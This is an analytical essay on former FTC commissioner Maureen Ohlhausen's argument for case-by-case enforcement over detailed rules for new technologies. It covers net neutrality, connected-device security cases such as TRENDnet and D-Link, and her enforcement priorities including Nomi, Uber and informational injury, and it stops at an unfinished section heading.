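# Maureen Ohlhausen's regulatory humility: enforcement before rules for new technologies

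## Her argument against detailed rules, and the broadband case behind it

Maureen Ohlhausen is an American antitrust lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from April 2012 to September 2018. She led it as Acting Chairman from January 2017 until the spring of 2018. She became known there for arguing that officials know too little about new technologies to write good detailed rules for them in advance, and should instead act against particular companies over particular harms. She called this argument regulatory humility. Before becoming a commissioner, she spent 11 years on the agency's staff. The FTC's biography of her lists posts from 1997 onward, including Director of the Office of Policy Planning from 2004 to 2008, where she led a task force on internet access. Since leaving the commission she has advised companies, first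 at the law firm Baker Botts and since January 2024 at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati (WSGR), whose big clients have included Alphabet and TikTok, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech in Spotlight as Ex-FTC Head Joins Silicon Valley Firm* (2024). Her WSGR profile lists her as co-chair of the antitrust practice.

### Section 5 and the three principles

Most of the FTC's work rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts or practices. A company breaks the ban on deception when it misleads people about something material, that is, something that would have changed their choice. FTC policy treats injury as likely in such cases, and the agency need not prove a separate loss.

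The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the firm made no false statement. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A firm that throws its customers' medical records into a dumpster can fail this test even if it made no promises about them. In *The Procrustean Problem with Prescriptive Regulation*, a speech to the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, Ohlhausen (2014) noted that the FTC counts financial, health and safety harms as substantial, but not emotional impact and other more subjective harms. She thought these limits had made the agency more effective than a looser "public interest" standard would have.

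In that speech, she asked technology regulators to be humble and to focus on consumer harm. A year later, in *Three Regulatory Principles to Promote Innovation*, Ohlhausen (2015) made choosing appropriate tools a third principle. She also defined regulatory humility as "recognizing the inherent limitations of regulation and acting according to those limits."

In the spring of 2015, Ohlhausen wanted agencies to spend their limited resources on "existing or extremely likely harms." By October, in *The Procrustean Problem of Prescriptive Regulation*, she had dropped "extremely," which brought her back to the standard in the unfairness test. This small difference matters a good deal when a technology is too new to have hurt many people yet.

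### The knowledge problem

Ohlhausen's regulatory humility draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central planner needs knowledge no single office can gather. She applied this argument to regulators, most fully in a 2015 law journal article, *The FCC's Knowledge Problem*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies.

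To write good rules for what companies in an industry may do in a given situation, an agency has to know what the situations are, but each company knows only its own. Outside the smallest and simplest fields, nobody can collect even a snapshot of such dispersed knowledge, so regulators rely on samples and averages. Much of the knowledge is also latent. A network engineer who decides when to shift traffic between servers draws on years of practice and may struggle to explain the decision to a colleague, let alone to an official. Ohlhausen called this practical skill, which people learn only by doing, *mētis*, a word she borrowed from the political scientist James C. Scott. The knowledge an agency does collect also goes stale. If the industry changes faster than the agency can study it, the agency falls further behind even if it studies constantly.

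The problem therefore gets worse as rules become more detailed and industries change faster. Ohlhausen conceded that it might be less acute in industries that evolve slowly over decades. She did not think more data would solve it, because "data-driven" decisions can look right and still be wrong. *Procrustes at the FCC* (2014), from her hosts at the Free State Foundation, repeated this point approvingly but added that she surely did not mean regulators should ignore data when they have it.

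Her best illustration is a 2003 FCC rule that required every high-definition cable box to include a FireWire port, a socket for moving media between devices, at an estimated cost of $5 a box. FireWire never caught on with consumers, and USB and Ethernet soon overtook it, but the requirement stayed in force for about seven years. She also described a harm that the FCC had failed to foresee. It had fixed the rates that national carriers paid to certain rural telephone companies, and once internet calling became cheap, those rates made schemes to inflate call traffic profitable. By one estimate, this cost the carriers $330 million to $440 million a year.

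Ohlhausen also drew on the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who argued in an 1850 essay that a bad economist counts only the visible effects of a policy, while a good one also counts those "which it is necessary to foresee." She concluded that regulators should tolerate the risk of a small harm now if preventing it would bring a much larger one later. This fits awkwardly with her use of Hayek, because Bastiat's advice requires foresight that regulators, on Hayek's account, mostly lack. An agency that cannot predict a new product's benefits is no better able to predict its harms, so ignorance alone is no reason to favor permission. Ohlhausen avoided this problem by having the agency wait for a specific alleged harm and investigate that, which changes what it has to know.

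### Why one case needs less knowledge than a rule

Ohlhausen opposed what she called prescriptive *ex ante* regulation, meaning detailed rules written before harm occurs, usually for a whole industry. She favored case-by-case enforcement after the fact (*ex post*), which is how the FTC mostly works. An investigator needs to understand only one company and its conduct in its market, and the FTC can compel that company to hand over its files, which hold most of the evidence. The decision binds only the parties, so any misreading of the technology has limited effect, and the agency can look at the facts afresh in the next case. Ohlhausen said this approach made room for what the technology policy scholar Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new things without first asking a regulator.

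She qualified the claim that a case binds only its parties, noting in a footnote that other companies will change their plans to avoid the same charge. Precedent is supposed to work this way, but the effect is that an FTC settlement can act as a rule for other companies in the industry, which had no chance to comment on it.

Ohlhausen still wanted the FTC to oversee companies. She told her 2014 audience that humility means officials "must work hard to educate ourselves and others about new developments." The FTC held workshops on subjects such as mobile device tracking and the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), published guidance for businesses, and taught consumers how to recover from identity theft. It also sued companies. She counted more than 100 spam and spyware cases, 50 over data security, and more than 20 under the children's online privacy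 law, with over $7 million in penalties from the last group. She favoured industry self-regulation too, provided the FTC could prosecute companies that broke the promises they made under it. She also asked Congress to expand the agency's power by repealing the FTC Act's exemption for common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve all customers on equal terms.

### Net neutrality

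That exemption is part of why broadband became her main example. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. Supporters feared that providers would block rival services or charge websites for decent access to customers, while opponents feared that rules would prevent business models from changing. Ohlhausen had led the FTC's inquiry into the question, and its 2007 report urged caution about broad rules.

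The FCC's powers depend on how it classifies a service under the Communications Act of 1934. Title II covers common carriers, which have heavy duties and may have their prices regulated. Title I covers "information services", which the FCC largely leaves alone. The FCC put cable broadband under Title I in 2002. But in 2010 it ordered broadband providers to disclose how they managed traffic, forbade them to block lawful content, and forbade fixed-line providers to discriminate unreasonably among sites and services. Verizon sued. In *Verizon v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2014), a federal appeals court, upheld the disclosure rule but struck down the other two because they amounted to common-carrier duties. The Act forbids the FCC to impose such duties on companies it has chosen not to class as common carriers.

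Two months later Ohlhausen compared Title II to the iron bed of Procrustes, who in Greek myth stretched short travellers and cut the limbs off tall ones to make them fit. The FCC had decided in 2002 that broadband did not belong under Title II and then, as she told it, restricted providers as if it did. After the ruling, the FCC could keep its rules only by forcing broadband into Title II, "no matter how badly it fit."

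*Verizon* is weak evidence for the knowledge problem. The FCC had argued that open networks feed a "virtuous circle" of innovation, and the D.C. Circuit found this reasonable and supported by substantial evidence. The court struck down the rules because of a classification, which Congress could have remedied by amending the statute, without any new facts about the internet. Ohlhausen reported this side of the ruling in her article, and added that the judges had also thought the available data did not settle the issue. The case does support her narrower claim that categories drawn up for separate telephone, radio and cable businesses no longer work when all of them sell the same thing.

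Her argument is stronger against the FCC's February 2015 decision, by a 3–2 vote, to reclassify broadband under Title II. The FCC banned blocking, throttling (deliberately slowing traffic) and paid prioritization, in which a website pays a provider for faster delivery. It acknowledged arguments that some paid prioritization could be beneficial, and that the practice was not widespread, but banned it over what it called "very real concerns about the chilling effects" it could have. Antitrust courts reserve outright bans for conduct that nearly always harms competition and judge other conduct case by case, and Ohlhausen wanted the same approach for broadband. Her example was America Online, which brought millions of people onto the internet while arguably breaking every neutrality principle. In the 1990s it charged publishers for access to its subscribers and sometimes favoured its own content.

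Bastiat's point about unseen effects can also support the FCC. A start-up that never launches because it cannot afford priority is as invisible as a service that a ban prevents, and the FCC had something close to this in mind when it wrote of chilling effects.

By reclassifying broadband providers as common carriers, the FCC also moved their broadband service out of the FTC's reach, which troubled Ohlhausen more than the bans did. In January 2015 the FTC had settled with TracFone, a prepaid mobile company that sold "unlimited" data plans and then slowed down heavy users even when its networks were not congested. Customers got $40 million in refunds. Ohlhausen thought the case showed that Section 5 could already deal with much of what worried net neutrality supporters. While she was Acting Chairman of the FTC, the FCC moved to undo the reclassification. In *Ohlhausen Says FTC Can Enforce Net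 Neutrality Principles*, she welcomed the proposal as a return of protections that customers had lost.

But TracFone was an easy case because the company had broken a promise. A provider that openly sells priority deceives nobody, so the FTC would have to show that the practice is unfair. To do that, it would have to weigh the benefits against the effects on consumers and competition across the market, which takes much the same knowledge as writing the rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's repeal of Title II in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), but criticised the FCC's reasons for thinking that FTC enforcement and antitrust law would protect consumers well enough. Bolema (2020) disputed that criticism in *There is Nothing Anemic About the FTC's Consumer Protection Capabilities*, a paper for the Free State Foundation.

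### Do enforcers know any better?

Ohlhausen acknowledged at the start of her analysis in *The FCC's Knowledge Problem* that all regulatory agencies face a knowledge problem and handle it with varying success. Enforcers also have to make predictions. She later explained that when the FTC closed its investigation of Google's search practices without a lawsuit, she had been considering where the search market was going. She thought later events supported her judgment, since apps and social media were cutting into desktop search. This was still a prediction about a fast-moving industry, but a mistake in one case binds fewer companies than a mistaken rule does.

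A scholarly objection comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the book from which Ohlhausen took the idea of *mētis*. Scott wrote there that large-scale capitalism flattens local knowledge much as states do, and that the book was not an argument for the unfettered markets Hayek favoured. On that view, a national broadband company setting one policy for millions of households is in something like the regulator's position. Ohlhausen could reply that a company that guesses wrong loses customers and soon hears about it, whereas the FireWire rule lasted seven years. That reply is good where customers can leave, but weaker in broadband, which she described as a market "where you are trying to get more competition."

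Ohlhausen faced two further challenges in April 2015, when she took questions at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington (Ohlhausen, 2015, *Regulatory Humility in Practice*). The moderator, Jeffrey Eisenach, opposed Title II himself but raised one of its claimed benefits, that a settled classification would end years of litigation and give companies certainty. Ohlhausen replied by returning to the myth of Procrustes, whose guests could be certain of fitting his bed. "Certainty is an important value," she said, but innovation mattered too, and the old telephone monopoly had offered a lot of certainty and little innovation.

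The answer is reasonable, but it understates how much her own case depends on certainty. She has regularly complained that under *ex ante* rules, an inventor whose product fits no category cannot tell what the law requires. She made the same complaint about the one part of the FCC's 2015 decision that did work case by case, a "general conduct" rule against unreasonably interfering with users or websites. The FCC would apply it by weighing factors such as free expression and investment, and she called it a "penumbra of uncertainty." She defends the FTC on the grounds that Section 5 comes with a test from Congress and decades of precedent, and the general conduct rule had neither. She makes this condition explicit in her October 2015 article, where she argues that a single case takes less information when the agency applies "generally applicable, well-understood legal principles." In a new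 field, those principles may be much less well understood when the first few companies face complaints. Eisenach raised a version of this problem with her about data security, where the FTC was suing companies without having written a standard.

The other challenge came from a man in the audience who worked for the American Foundation for the Blind. He thought the FCC had done a reasonable job with rules that make televisions and communications devices accessible, but that office software was different. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, employers work out reasonable accommodations with workers case by case. But if a blind worker cannot use the company's customer database, the employer cannot rewrite the code, and the Act does not require the firm that wrote it to do so. Either the employer struggles with a problem it cannot fix, or the worker does not get the job.

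Ohlhausen replied that the FTC has only the powers Congress gives it and that she saw no obvious tool for this. He pressed her to leave the FTC aside and say what the right policy would be. She talked about her mother, who has a severe eye disability, and her hopes for voice-controlled televisions and self-driving cars. Innovation, she suggested, might serve people whose needs the mass market had missed. "I don't have a solution," she said, at least not one the FTC could deliver tomorrow.

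The exchange shows a drawback of the feature she valued most, that a decision binds only the parties. Here, the only firm that can fix the problem is not a party. The knowledge problem is also milder than usual in this case, because blind users can say quite precisely what stops them from using a program. In her defence, she had aimed her argument at agencies writing rules for fast-changing industries, and it does not rule out Congress placing a duty on software developers, though she did not propose this.

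## Connected devices: whether to act before harm appears

The Internet of Things was an early test of this approach because in 2013 most of the products and most of their possible harms had yet to appear. In *The Internet of Things and The FTC*, Ohlhausen (2013) told the US Chamber of Commerce that the agency should first study the technology, the business models it makes possible and any existing rules or self-regulation. It should then use what it has learned to teach consumers and companies how to reduce the risks. If a particular device harms people, the agency should sue under Section 5. When harms arise, officials should check whether existing law can deal with them "before assuming that new rules are required."

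Her example of enforcement was a case the FTC had settled the month before. TRENDnet sold internet-connected cameras for home security and baby monitoring and claimed they were secure, but faulty software let anyone who had a camera's internet address watch its video. Hackers posted live feeds from nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs. Under the settlement, TRENDnet had to stop misrepresenting its security, tell customers about the flaws and how to fix them, and set up a full security program. Ohlhausen thought such cases also helped other companies, since one bad product can damage a young technology's reputation. But the remedy came too late for the families whose video had been posted, and the legal question was fairly easy because TRENDnet, like TracFone, had broken a promise.

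In the same speech, however, she supported a federal law on data security and breach notification, meaning a duty to tell people when someone has compromised their personal information. At the time, 47 states had similar but not identical notification laws, and she wanted a single standard so that companies would know what to do and consumers would know what to expect. She was still asking Congress for such a law in 2017.

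### The 2015 staff report

The FTC held a one-day workshop on connected devices in November 2013, and its staff published their conclusions in *Privacy & Security in a Connected World* in January 2015. They advised companies to build security in from the start, test products before launch, and fix known flaws for as long as was feasible. They also recommended data minimization, which means collecting only the data that is needed and deleting it when it is no longer needed. They thought a law specifically about connected devices would be premature, but asked Congress for two general laws, one on data security and breach notification and the other setting baseline privacy standards for all companies. According to the FTC's announcement, the commissioners voted 4–1 to issue the report, with Ohlhausen concurring and Commissioner Joshua Wright, an economist, voting no.

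Ohlhausen had two objections, and TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, quoted both at length. On baseline privacy law she wrote, "I do not see the current need for such legislation." She thought Section 5 already required companies to give notice and get opt-in consent before collecting sensitive personal information, and covered uses of data that fail the unfairness test. Laws for particular sectors, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, added more protections. She wanted to know which current harms a new law would address that the FTC could not.

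FTC staff pointed to gaps in existing law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might not apply to an insurer that set a customer's premium using data it took directly from their fitness tracker. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects a diagnosis held by a doctor or insurer, but not the same diagnosis typed into many health apps. Ohlhausen could reply that Section 5 covers the app, because a diagnosis is plainly sensitive. Her reply works less well when a company infers something sensitive from data that does not seem sensitive. Researchers in Germany had used unencrypted smart meter readings to work out which television show a person was watching. The law professor Scott Peppet pointed to research that used ordinary phone sensors to infer stress levels and the progression of Parkinson's disease. A rule about collecting sensitive information does not obviously apply to a company that collects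 only movement data.

FTC staff gave two reasons for data minimization. A large store of data attracts thieves and makes any breach worse, and thieves cannot steal what a company has deleted or never collected. Companies may also be tempted to use old data in ways customers never expected. In 2010, for example, the founders of *XY*, a defunct magazine for gay youth, were negotiating to sell customer records dating back as far as 1996 in bankruptcy, and FTC staff told them to delete the records.

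The recommendation was mild. Staff imagined a skin patch whose maker wants to record each wearer's exact location, in case it later adds a feature for finding nearby treatment. They suggested that the company consider waiting to collect locations until the feature exists, or asking for a zip code instead. If it needed the exact location, it could disclose the collection prominently and get consent. A company could also keep data after removing the details that identify people.

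Ohlhausen acknowledged this flexibility but still found the advice "overly prescriptive." She wrote that staff had not examined costs or benefits and were urging companies to delete valuable data "primarily to avoid hypothetical future harms." She compared this to the precautionary principle, the idea that one should avoid an activity until it looks safe. In her speech *The Internet of Everything* that September, Ohlhausen (2015) said the deleted data could have "many unanticipated beneficial uses."

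A benefit nobody has anticipated is at least as hypothetical as a future breach. Breaches were hardly speculative by 2015, when the FTC had already brought several cases alleging that companies could have limited the damage by disposing of customer records they no longer needed. Her complaint about the missing analysis is harder to answer, because staff did not estimate how much harm data minimization would prevent on connected devices or what it would cost.

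Wright made that complaint the center of his dissent and went further, opposing publication of the recommendations. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright*, Wright (2015) argued that a one-day workshop and the public comments around it could not support advice on so wide a subject. He also doubted that the advice would be voluntary in practice, because companies might reasonably fear that the FTC would treat a failure to follow it as a violation. He accepted that companies must maintain reasonable security, because deciding what is reasonable already involves weighing costs against benefits.

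Four months later, Wright (2015), in *How to Regulate the Internet of Things Without Harming its Future*, gave an example of the kind of figures he wanted. One economist had estimated that adding apple and cinnamon to Cheerios was worth $66.8 million a year to consumers, so even minor new products can matter a lot. Wright also responded "frankly, so what?" to the staff's remark that it was "stunning" that fewer than 10,000 homes could generate 150 million data points a day.

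Wright's position differed slightly from Ohlhausen's. He thought the agency should measure the costs before making recommendations. Ohlhausen also complained that nobody had weighed them, but the knowledge problem, as she described it, gives reason to doubt that anyone could do so reliably for products that barely exist.

### What she said in 2017

In March 2017, two months after becoming Acting Chairman, Ohlhausen spoke about connected devices at a cybersecurity conference. According to the Benton Institute's *Acting Federal Trade Commission Chairman Ohlhausen*, a short summary of the *Guardian*'s story on her remarks, she called the FTC "not primarily a regulator" and wanted manufacturers to settle best practices among themselves. She said the agency would ask whether something "harms consumers right now or is likely to cause harm," rather than speculate about harm five years away. She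 said a risk that had not yet appeared "may well materialize, but a solution may materialize at the same time."

The press was scathing, with headlines such as Gizmodo's *Trump's Acting FTC Chair Thinks Our Next Big Internet Disaster Might Solve Itself* and Uproxx's *Trump's FTC Head Hopes Disasters That Crash The Internet Will Simply Fix Themselves*. These headlines leave out the word "likely," which commits the agency to acting before anyone gets hurt if harm is probable enough. A paraphrase in the coverage also leaves it out, saying she thought the FTC should not act on a potential harm until it manifests, which is stricter than the words the reporters quoted. Digital Trends' *FTC head wants the Internet of Things to regulate itself* was closer to her position, although her version of self-regulation kept the FTC as a backstop.

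Gizmodo also made the serious argument that insecure devices had already done obvious harm the previous October. If so, Ohlhausen's own standard called for action, regardless of any hope that a solution would turn up.

She stated the position more carefully that June, at a workshop on connected cars that the FTC held with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Acting Chairman's Opening Remarks Connected Car Workshop*, Ohlhausen (2017) told a story about a forerunner of Daimler-Benz, whose researchers supposedly predicted in the early 1900s that the world would buy about a million cars, because only a million people could train as chauffeurs. She again called for regulatory humility, because future benefits and harms are both hard to predict. She said the FTC Act directed the agency to "actual or likely consumer injuries." She also noted that about 40,000 people had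 died in American car accidents in 2016 and that connected cars promised to reduce that number significantly, so a rule that delayed them could result in more deaths.

SC Magazine reported that she wanted lawmakers to "ease up" on rules for self-driving cars. In the speech, however, she warned fellow regulators against unnecessary or duplicative regulation, and her request to lawmakers was for a new law on data security and breaches.

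Her argument is easier to make for cars, since NHTSA already writes safety standards in advance. At the 2013 workshop, a researcher described breaking into a car's built-in communications unit and controlling its engine and brakes, though he thought the risk to owners at that time was "incredibly small." If that risk grows, NHTSA can act whatever the FTC decides, but no agency has a similar role for cheap connected cameras.

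### Mirai and harm to third parties

The attack that *Gizmodo* had in mind used Mirai, malicious software that took over cameras, video recorders and other devices and joined them into a botnet, a network that an attacker controls remotely. In October 2016 attackers used it to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites. Twitter, Spotify, the *New York Times* and other sites became unreachable for a time. Grande (2017), in *FTC Tests Limits Of Data Security Power In D-Link Action*, wrote of "millions" of hijacked devices, which was probably too high. Antonakakis and colleagues measured the botnet in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) and put its peak at about 600,000 devices.

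Most of the people who lost access to those sites had not bought the devices responsible, which is a problem for Ohlhausen's position. Someone whose camera joins a botnet may notice nothing while the camera still works, so buyers have little reason to pay more for security, and makers have little fear of losing customers if they don't provide it.

Her steps from 2013 had also largely been tried. FTC staff had studied the problem and warned in January 2015 that attackers could gather large numbers of insecure devices for this kind of attack, and that makers of cheap devices might lack an economic reason to keep updating them. Education had made little progress. The staff cited a report that about 40,000 of 46,000 buyers of one connected camera had not installed an update that fixed a security flaw.

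Enforcement remained possible because the unfairness test covers injury to consumers without requiring that they be the company's own customers. But a case would be hard to build, because the injury comes directly from a criminal rather than the manufacturer, each device contributes only a small part of the attack, and each person may lose only a few hours' access to a website. By then, someone following Ohlhausen's own order of steps would have had good reason to ask whether existing law was enough.

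### The D-Link vote

The FTC sued D-Link, a Taiwanese maker of routers and cameras, and its American subsidiary in January 2017. The FTC said the company had advertised "advanced network security" while selling cameras with the built-in username "guest" and password "guest," and had left a private software key on a public website for six months. ITPro's *FTC* reported that the charges also covered the danger that intruders would add the devices to a botnet. The complaint did not allege that anyone had broken in. The commission voted 2–1 to sue, with Ohlhausen voting no.

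Ohlhausen dissented "without providing her reasoning," Grande noted, and lawyers guessed at her reasons. Julie Brill, a former Democratic commissioner, said that Ohlhausen had "a more exacting standard for harm" but that a number of things could have caused the dissent. Later that month Ohlhausen said the FTC should choose its cases based on real rather than speculative harms, according to Next TV's *FTC's Ohlhausen*. That view is the obvious explanation for her vote, but the remark does not confirm it. D-Link Systems (2017), the American subsidiary, nevertheless urged the court in a February brief to agree with her dissent.

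The court did side with D-Link on the unfairness claim. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC's "Unfairness" Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* reports that Judge James Donato dismissed three of the six counts in September 2017. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, he accepted that the FTC had authority to bring an unfairness claim over data security but found that it had alleged a "mere possibility of injury at best." It was "just as possible" that the devices would never cause substantial injury. So the requirement that injury be "likely" has some force in court, and a serious flaw alone may not meet it.

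Three deception counts survived and led to a settlement in July 2019. D-Link agreed to run a comprehensive software security program, which JD Supra reported would last 20 years and include telling customers when security updates would end. The judge had suggested that the unfairness claim might have survived if the FTC had tied it to D-Link's advertising, but the agency never amended it. The outcome supports case-by-case enforcement where a company has promoted its security. The FTC has much less basis for a case against a company that sells the same camera without making claims about security.

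### Later device security laws

Governments have since written rules that also cover manufacturers that say nothing about security. In 2018 California passed the first American state law on the security of connected devices, which took effect in January 2020. It requires "reasonable" security features. A device that people can log in to over the internet can meet that standard by having a unique password or by making the buyer set a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state attorney general, can enforce the law. The UK's rules, in force since April 2024, ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to say how long they will provide security updates.

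The EU went much further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that connects to a network or another device. Under the timetable the EU adopted, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026. The main duties, which include secure design and security updates over a defined support period, apply from December 2027.

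The knowledge problem is more serious for some of these laws than for others. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, told the FTC's 2013 workshop that he would not know what to write if someone asked him for a regulation. He expected people would end up "having to experience problems before we understand the nature of the problems." That supports Ohlhausen, at least against a broad code. But Marc Rogers of the security company Lookout told the same workshop that default passwords "should never pass through into production space." Officials could act on that without predicting how the industry would develop. A ban on one known bad practice also carries less risk than the FCC's FireWire rule, since it leaves manufacturers free to choose anything better. The EU's law requires officials to know far more, so her warnings apply to it with more force.

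It is hard to tell so far whether any of this has made devices safer or kept useful products off the market. The EU's main duties have not begun, and the UK's rules are less than three years old. Comparing countries may not help much either, because a manufacturer that changes its passwords for California or Britain has little reason to keep a less secure version elsewhere. Old devices also make any effect harder to measure, since a camera sold in 2016 can stay plugged in for years after the law changes.

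## Actual injury as the test: her priorities as Acting Chairman

A few weeks after voting against the D-Link suit, Ohlhausen told a conference of consumer protection lawyers which cases she wanted the FTC to bring. In *Opening Keynote*, Ohlhausen (2017) asked that every lawsuit, settlement, report and even tweet from the agency answer two questions: "How were consumers harmed? And how does this action address that harm?"

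She announced three reforms. The FTC would return to its "bread-and-butter" work against fraud, particularly schemes aimed at veterans, service members and small businesses. These cases rarely make new law, but they clearly help victims and honest competitors, and fraud has no benefits to weigh against the harm. In other cases the agency would look for actual or likely concrete injury, or for broken promises that harmed consumers, rather than focus on "speculative injury" or "subjective types of harm."

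Her third reform was to narrow broad demands for documents from legitimate businesses and give them more guidance. The FTC closed about two-thirds of its data security investigations because it found the company's practices reasonable, but the public read only about the others. She promised to have staff draw lessons from the closed cases so that companies could learn which practices were acceptable, not just which to avoid.

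Her question about remedies reflected several earlier dissents. She had opposed settlements with the makers of two apps for tracking skin blemishes because the orders required costly trials to show that the apps worked as well as a dermatologist, a claim neither company had made. She also objected when the FTC required POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, to support certain health claims with two randomized trials. The D.C. Circuit later threw out the requirement for a second trial. She argued that such orders can keep true and useful information from consumers.

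### Nomi

Nomi Technologies was a start-up that helped shops study how customers moved around. It detected the MAC address, an identifying number that every phone with Wi-Fi broadcasts, and stored a scrambled version. Its privacy policy promised that people could opt out on its website "as well as at any retailer using Nomi's technology." The website opt-out worked and covered every store, but for nearly a year no store offered a way to opt out on site. In April 2015 the FTC voted 3–2 to settle a deception case against the company.

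In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) accepted that Nomi's policy was partly inaccurate but thought the FTC should have used its discretion not to sue. The evidence suggested that the error had hurt nobody and that Nomi had gained nothing from it. Nomi had no duty to offer an opt-out, because it was a contractor that collected no personally identifiable information. She feared that applying "de facto strict liability" to a young company in that position would teach others to do "only the bare minimum on privacy."

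Wright also dissented, and he disputed that there had been any deception. Of the people who viewed the privacy policy, 3.8% opted out online, compared with less than 1% for one method of opting out of targeted advertising. He inferred that people who cared about opting out had done so on the website, so the promise about stores had not changed their decisions.

The majority answered both dissents in *Statement of Chairwoman Ramirez, Commissioner Brill, and Commissioner McSweeny* (2015). The FTC presumes that an express promise matters to consumers, and the majority described how Nomi's could have. Someone reluctant to give their phone's address to an unfamiliar company might have planned to opt out in a store, or to avoid stores that used Nomi. That person would have concluded from the lack of a sign that the store did not track phones. The other 96.2% could have included many such people.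 The majority also noted that the original address is easy to recover from Nomi's scrambled version, which weakens Ohlhausen's point about identifiable information.

The FTC made the order final that August after taking public comments. In a second *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, Ohlhausen (2015) used the comments as evidence that the case would discourage companies from offering choices. One lawyer had already advised businesses to make sure the benefits of a privacy notice outweighed the risks when the law did not require one. Nomi had reacted to the investigation by deleting the promise about stores. In *Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill*, Brill (2015) replied that Nomi and many of its competitors still offered an online opt-out.

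Neither side had good evidence about incentives. Many of the comments were predictions by trade groups and free-market think tanks about what companies would do, and Brill's evidence covered a few months of behavior in one small industry. Ohlhausen's argument about proportion was stronger. The order mainly barred Nomi from misrepresenting people's choices again, but it would last 20 years, and several commenters thought staff could instead have told the company about the mistake and checked that it fixed it.

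### Uber

Her other question, whether the remedy fits the harm, came up in the Uber settlement of January 2017. The FTC alleged that Uber had advertised median yearly incomes of more than $90,000 for its drivers in New York and more than $74,000 in San Francisco, when the real medians were $61,000 and $53,000. Uber had also offered car leases from $119 a week, while the median lease payment was above $200. Uber agreed to pay $20 million, which the FTC would use to refund drivers. The Commission approved the settlement by a vote of 2–1.

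Ohlhausen said in the keynote that the sum was "an order of magnitude higher than our best evidence of consumer harm," which implies evidence of roughly $2 million in harm. She complained that FTC staff had begun to seek disgorgement, meaning a company's total revenues from the conduct, in cases that did not involve fraud. Companies were then threatened with huge payments out of proportion to any injury, and settled.

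But a driver's loss is hard to calculate because it depends on what the driver would have earned elsewhere and how much extra they paid for a car. The $29,000 gap between the advertised and actual medians in New York doesn't measure it, since drivers were paid for the work they did. When harm is hard to trace, a remedy limited to provable harm will often be too small. It also does little to deter a company that expects to get away with some of its false claims. This settlement paid drivers, although Ohlhausen said such settlements do not make consumers better off.

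The law has since moved closer to her position. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's usual way of winning money in court. TechFreedom (2021) explained that under the most direct method left, the agency must first win an administrative case and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." That would make a payment like Uber's harder to obtain in court. The argument continues over civil penalties, which the FTC can seek under some other laws. ITIF's *The FTC's Weak Case Against Uber One Could Cost Consumers* (2026) criticizes a suit over Uber's subscription service in which the penalties could reach tens of billions of dollars.

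### Informational injury

By September 2017 Ohlhausen had a name for the harms that consumers suffer from privacy and data security failures. In *Painting the Privacy Landscape*, Ohlhausen (2017) called them informational injury. She did not try to define injury from first principles. Instead she looked back over the FTC's cases and found at least five types:

- Deception that undermines a choice. The FTC alleged in 2011 that Google had told new Gmail users it would use their sign-up details only for email, and then used them to fill a new social network.
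- Financial injury. Thieves allegedly used tax return data from TaxSlayer, a tax preparation company, to file fraudulent returns, which delayed customers' refunds.
- Health or safety injury. Accusearch sold illegally obtained phone records, and stalkers and abusive former spouses used them to follow and harass people.
- Unwarranted intrusion. Franchisees of Aaron's, a rent-to-own chain, put software on rented computers that let employees secretly take webcam pictures of customers at home.
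- Reputational injury. The drug company Eli Lilly disclosed a list of more than 600 email addresses belonging to people who used Prozac.

Ohlhausen's idea of injury covers much more than lost money. Even her financial category includes the hours people spend recovering from identity theft and products they can no longer use. She put TRENDnet's cameras in that category because buyers couldn't use them until a software update arrived, though most parents would probably have called strangers watching a crib an intrusion. At the American Enterprise Institute in 2015, she had already said that substantial harm could involve children's information, real-time location and "quiet enjoyment of the home."

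Ohlhausen warned that "not all of these types of injury, standing alone, would be sufficient" for liability, and said the FTC had never brought an unfairness case over reputational injury alone. A company that breaks a promise of confidentiality can be liable for deception over any of the five types on her list, but one that made no promise faces much less risk of liability unless someone loses money or is physically harmed. The list does not include emotional distress as a separate type.

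She had also been cautious that February, when the FTC settled with the television maker Vizio over its collection of data on what people watched. She supported the case but questioned the FTC's labeling of viewing habits as "sensitive." She wrote that there might be good policy reasons for the label, but "we cannot find a practice unfair based primarily on public policy."

The FTC held a workshop on the subject in December 2017. In *Remarks at the FTC Informational Injury Workshop*, Ohlhausen (2017) said that many of the agency's cases had dealt with "low hanging fruit," where the harm was obvious to everyone. She wanted a framework for harder cases, including a way to tell when another agency or law would work better than FTC enforcement.

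In *PrivacyCon 2018 Opening Remarks*, Ohlhausen (2018) reported that panelists agreed that privacy failures cause more than financial harm, that government should intervene only over injury, and that some injuries do not justify intervention. They also agreed that acting before harm and acting after it both have drawbacks. But they disagreed widely about what counts as an injury, so their agreement to limit intervention to injury settled little. Some included an increased risk of future costs, or going against a person's expectations without any benefit to them. Ohlhausen thought some of the definitions "would sweep in nearly any information collection."

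### Harms that are hard to prove

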